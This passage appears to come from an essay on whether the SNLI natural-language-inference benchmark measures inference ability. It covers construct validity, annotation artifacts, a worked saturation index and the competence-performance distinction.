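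Which side is right depends on the purpose. Manning's standard suits a search engine, which needs to find what ordinary readers would accept. But testing what a model can infer requires the linguists' categories, because a single accuracy figure combines inferences from grammar, word meaning and plausibility. SNLI's labels came from crowd workers and don't record the kind of inference, so a score of 93 percent doesn't show which kinds a model can make. Later challenge sets such as HANS were closer to what Zaenen and colleagues had asked for.

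Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the practice of letting typical annotators decide "entailment by democracy". They consider it reasonable for studying how entailment works in everyday language, but it provides no basis for saying that the majority is wrong. Because people make systematic errors of reasoning, a model could score well by copying those errors, such as accepting the added "said the report" in the MultiNLI pair about hospital beds.

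This objection matters less for most SNLI pairs than it would for pairs about probabilities or legal conditions. A logician who accepts the same-picture rule will agree with the annotators that a dog is an animal and that a sleeping woman is not hiking. The objection matters more at high accuracy, where a model loses points for reading more strictly than the annotators. The looser standard need not mean accepting every majority label, since Manning's requirement that judges be careful gives some reason to overrule a hasty majority.

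### Construct validity

Inference ability can't be observed directly, so a test score is only indirect evidence of it. Psychologists have the same problem with abilities such as verbal reasoning. Since Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), they have used the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. To assess SNLI's construct validity, we can ask whether its sentence pairs cover the ability to infer, whether a model can score well without that ability, and whether the score predicts performance on other inference tasks.

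SNLI covers a small part of inference. Its premises describe visible scenes, so it includes few inferences about what someone said, what would happen under some condition, or what follows from several facts together. Even a perfect score would show little about whether a model can make those inferences. SNLI covers much more of what is needed to test the narrower claim that a model can judge inferences from captions.

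A model can answer SNLI items correctly without inference, but how much that matters depends on its score. A model can reach about 78 to 81 percent by using wording clues in the hypothesis and guessing where they fail. The 2015 classifier's 78.2 percent is therefore not evidence of inference by itself, although that classifier did see both the premise and the hypothesis. A score of 92 percent requires something more, which could be inference or clues that depend on both sentences.

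SNLI accuracy predicts large differences between models fairly well. RoBERTa-large scores about 2 points higher than BERT-base on SNLI and is also much better on HANS when both are trained on MultiNLI. But BERT models with nearly identical MultiNLI scores differed by tens of points on parts of HANS. High benchmark accuracy is therefore better evidence about a generation of models than about the particular model someone plans to use. The PASCAL organisers similarly warned in 2005 that results on their data do not directly predict performance in any particular application.

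### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, propose four requirements for a benchmark:

1. Good performance should imply robust performance on the task within the benchmark's domain.
2. The labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
3. The test should have enough statistical power to detect the differences that matter.
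4. The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases in models and should not reward them.

SNLI best meets the third criterion, statistical power. With 9,824 test pairs, a one-point difference between two trained models is usually detectable. Its labels are less reliable, since about 15 percent of the development pairs have a gold label that only three of five annotators chose. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, also found that the hypotheses workers wrote contain stereotypes about gender, race and age, and a model can gain accuracy by learning them.

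The first requirement covers only the benchmark's own domain, so SNLI doesn't fail it just because a model trained on captions does badly on contracts. The relevant evidence against SNLI comes from new sentence pairs about similar scenes. Three of the four networks that Glockner and colleagues tested lost more than 20 points of accuracy when one word or short phrase in a caption changed.

Researchers often respond to high scores by collecting pairs that current models get wrong, as Nie and colleagues did for ANLI. Bowman and Dahl argue that this doesn't make a benchmark valid. This method removes whatever the target model already does well, including inferences that are essential to the task, and so can make the data less varied. The remaining pairs show where one model fails, which may have little to do with how common or important an inference is. A later model could score higher on such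 a test while getting worse at the removed inferences.

Adversarial collection is useful for finding errors and producing training data, but Bowman and Dahl object to using it as the main solution to a benchmark's lack of validity. Selecting examples that models get wrong can itself lower scores, just as clues in the wording can raise them.

### Claims about general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make a broader objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that benchmarks such as GLUE, which includes MultiNLI, are similarly presented as measures of general language understanding. Any dataset comes from particular sources and reflects particular choices, and calling it general hides those limits. They recommend tests with a specific, stated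 purpose, along with other ways to examine what a system does.

Bowman and colleagues hoped that NLI would test domain-general approaches to meaning, and a collection of captions can't do that alone. A defender of SNLI could reply that a narrow test can still indicate a broad ability, as vocabulary tests in people correlate strongly with other verbal skills. But that correlation may not hold for models trained on thousands of questions in the test's own format. Boglioni and colleagues found that gains on one outside dataset sometimes went with losses on another, after they removed the trend shared with SNLI accuracy.

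These problems are also common in newer benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure abilities that have no agreed definition, and only about 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. The researchers recommend that designers define the ability, try to measure nothing else, sample the task representatively, and explain why the score supports their claim.

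SNLI does well on some of these points. Its designers explained the same-picture rule and published detailed agreement figures. Its main weakness is that it doesn't measure inference alone, because having people write sentences to fit a label made the label easier to guess.

### The saturation index

People often call SNLI saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the state in which the best models can no longer be reliably told apart and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. They measure it with an index based on the top k scores, where k is normally 5. Let s₁ be the best score, sₖ the k-th best and n the number of test examples. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

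SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + sₖ(1 − sₖ)] / nᵅ},

and the index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE.

The index is 1 when the top scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. With the exponent α = 1, the formula uses the real number of test examples. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 to reduce the influence of test size, so that a few benchmarks with very large test sets don't dominate the comparison.

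The top five scores in SNLI's official table are 93.1, 92.3, 92.1, 91.9 and 91.6 percent. With n = 9,824, nᵅ is about 99.1, and

SE = √[(0.931 × 0.069 + 0.916 × 0.084) / 99.1] ≈ 0.0377.

The gap is 0.015, so R is about 0.40 and S is about 0.85. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of S from 0.7 up to 0.9 as high saturation and higher values as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 were in one of these two categories.

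SNLI's result depends heavily on α and on which scores are included.

| Top five scores | α | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official table (93.1 to 91.6) | 0.5 | 0.85 | High |
| Official table | 0 | 0.998 | Very high |
| Official table | 1 | 0.0000002 | Very low |
| Without the 93.1 (92.3 to 91.3) | 0.5 | 0.94 | Very high |
| With the provisional 94.7 (94.7 to 91.9) | 0.5 | 0.54 | Moderate |

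With α = 0.5, the formula treats SNLI's 9,824 test pairs as if there were only 99, and two models would have to differ by more than 7 points to count as distinguishable. With α = 1, the 1.5-point gap is almost four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Akhtar and colleagues report that changing α from 0.5 to 1 barely affects how benchmarks rank (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3 percent of benchmarks stay in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for comparing many benchmarks than for classifying one.

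Neither setting accounts for differences between training runs. Published SNLI scores for RoBERTa-large alone span 1.4 points, nearly as much as the gap between first and fifth place. The scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another, even if the top five trained models really differ in accuracy.

### What a plateau leaves open

The index can't show whether scores are near a ceiling, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call a plateau that a better model could still exceed "stagnation", and they acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. For SNLI, the ChaosNLI votes suggest a limit of about 96.2 percent, so scores could probably still rise somewhat above 93 percent. The official table has also had no new entries since 2021, so its narrow spread can't show how far apart the leading models of 2026 would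 score.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou draw a different distinction, between two kinds of saturation. In ceiling saturation, the strongest two or three models score around 95 percent or more. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90 percent, and the test can no longer separate strong models from weak ones. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete, since an exam is still useful when a few excellent students get full marks. SNLI's official scores have not reached 95 percent, but most large pretrained models fine-tuned on it now score above 90. It still separates prompted models, which scored between 82 and 90 percent in Srikanth and Rudinger's tests.

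A plateau below 100 percent may also come from the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the input X removes. What remains has two sources: missing information that someone could supply, and ambiguity that no further information would resolve. For SNLI, the same-picture rule is information that a prompt could supply. Whether a dog playing with a football is "obviously" happy may have no settled answer.

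Majumdar applies the saturation index to benchmarks in several areas and treats high saturation at scores well below perfect as a sign of ambiguity. This partly fits SNLI, where about half of a strong model's errors are on disputed pairs. But stagnation would produce the same pattern, and the estimate of 96.2 percent suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain the whole gap.

Saturation therefore doesn't show whether models have mastered inference. Akhtar and colleagues write that it can be a sign of mastery if the benchmark is valid, so validity has to be established first. They also suggest that adversarial collection may keep a benchmark useful for longer, but Bowman and Dahl's argument implies that a test can stay difficult and still measure the wrong thing.

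### Whether old failures still count

Critics of SNLI argue that a test measures inference only if a system that can't infer anything would fail it. Hypothesis-only classifiers never see the premise, so they can't infer how the hypothesis relates to it, yet they label about 70 percent of the pairs correctly. Models that see both sentences also lose accuracy when clues in the wording suggest the wrong label. On this view, SNLI scores have always measured skill at finding such clues, and later gains only show that models found more of them.

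Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) take a more moderate position in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*. They note that researchers have questioned whether SNLI measures inferential competence, and argue that progress requires a clearer account of what models learn as well as higher accuracy.

The critics' argument about shortcuts works well for scores up to about 80 percent. Above 90, it also has to assume that shortcuts involving both sentences supply most of the remaining correct answers. HANS shows that some such shortcuts exist, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole difference. There may also be shortcuts that no one has found yet. That possibility is a reason for caution with any test, but it doesn't show that a score above 90 on SNLI reflects no inference ability.

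Bowman, who led the creation of SNLI, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers often exaggerate the weaknesses of language models. One example is how later papers cited a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, which confused reading-comprehension systems by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. These papers presented the result as a fact about current systems, although the models tested were older than BERT and their successors did much better. Bowman also warns that low scores on adversarially collected tests are easy to misread. Exaggerating weaknesses, Bowman argues, makes researchers less credible when they describe real harms and leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

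Writing about SNLI, Torres-Moreno and colleagues state that transformer models, the type of network behind BERT, RoBERTa and GPT, tend to exploit superficial artifacts. They cite a 2018 paper by Gururangan and colleagues as evidence. That paper could not have shown this, because its three full models were DAM, ESIM and DIIN, none of which is a pretrained transformer. Later experiments on BERT and RoBERTa do support a weaker version of the claim.

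Some of the old failures, such as BERT's errors on swapped subjects and objects in HANS, have since disappeared. Others, such as treating one of two alternatives as fact, remained in BERT-large. Bowman's argument is a good reason to test newer models before repeating old claims about them, but it doesn't show that they would pass, and the leading models of 2026 have no published scores on HANS.

Much of the dispute disappears once claims about the dataset are separated from claims about models. SNLI's pairs haven't changed since 2015, so the 2018 finding that many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone still holds. A finding about ESIM, however, applies to other models only as far as they resemble it. High SNLI accuracy can be weak evidence of inference ability even if current models have that ability, in which case other tests are needed to show it. The sides still disagree about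 how far to presume that an untested model shares its predecessors' faults. The mixed results on HANS give little support to a general presumption either way.

### Right answers by another route

Some people would say that a model can infer, however it works, if it gives the right label for every pair anyone could write. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against this kind of view with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block denies that it is intelligent, because all the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the table.

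No real system could work that way for sentence pairs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible sequences of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to store. A model that was right about every pair would have to use regularities in language and the world, though not necessarily the ones people use. Whether that would count as inference depends on what we mean by the word, so it can't be determined from a benchmark score.

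Nobody can test a model on every sentence pair, so even someone who cares only about correct answers has a practical reason to care how the model reaches them. The process is evidence of how the model will do on pairs outside the test. A model that has learned that "or" leaves both alternatives open will probably handle new sentences with "or", while one that got the same test pairs right by matching words probably won't.

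Arkoudas and Batzoglou try to assess the reasoning process by requiring models to write logical proofs that a program can check. OpenAI's o4-mini was reported to score 99.5 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition that asks only for final answers, but it scored 6 percent on one of their proof-writing tasks. The related model o3, which had scored slightly lower than o4-mini on the AIME, scored 22 percent on the same task. Proofs also require skills that a correct answer doesn't, such as following an unfamiliar notation, so the low score doesn't measure reasoning alone.

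Torres-Moreno and colleagues instead built a system whose decisions people can inspect. It calculates 17 features of each pair, such as how many things in the hypothesis are equivalent or opposed to things in the premise, and combines them with a simple statistical formula. It scores 83 percent on SICK. People can see which features decided an answer, but they still have to judge whether comparing sentences in this way is inference or more careful word matching.

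### Competence and performance

*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. A tired person may misread a sentence they can understand. *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to AI and argues that a machine's failure may likewise come from the conditions of the test rather than a missing ability.

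Several SNLI results fit this description. Base versions of Llama did poorly without examples and much better after seeing one, though a single example can't have taught them much about inference. A model that hasn't learned SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same picture may wrongly label a pair neutral after correctly inferring that the two events could both happen.

The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure. To prevent this, anyone who attributes a failure to performance should predict what will remove it, and the remedy shouldn't teach the missing inference. Stating the same-picture rule in a prompt would be a fair test, because a model can't learn from the rule which activities exclude each other. Training on thousands of HANS-like pairs would be a poor test, because a model could learn the ability, or a new shortcut, from the training.

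Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a related inconsistency in current models, which often used an invalid step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they had to judge it alone. Lack of knowledge about the step probably doesn't explain the error, but the knowledge wasn't reliable enough to prevent it. Someone who wants to understand the model may reasonably credit it with some competence, even though the result is unusable for anyone who needs a correct proof.

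High scores can also hide differences between models. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 BERT models on HANS. All of them started from the same pretrained network, so they began with the same information about grammar. Their nearly identical MultiNLI scores did not show which ones had learned to use that information.
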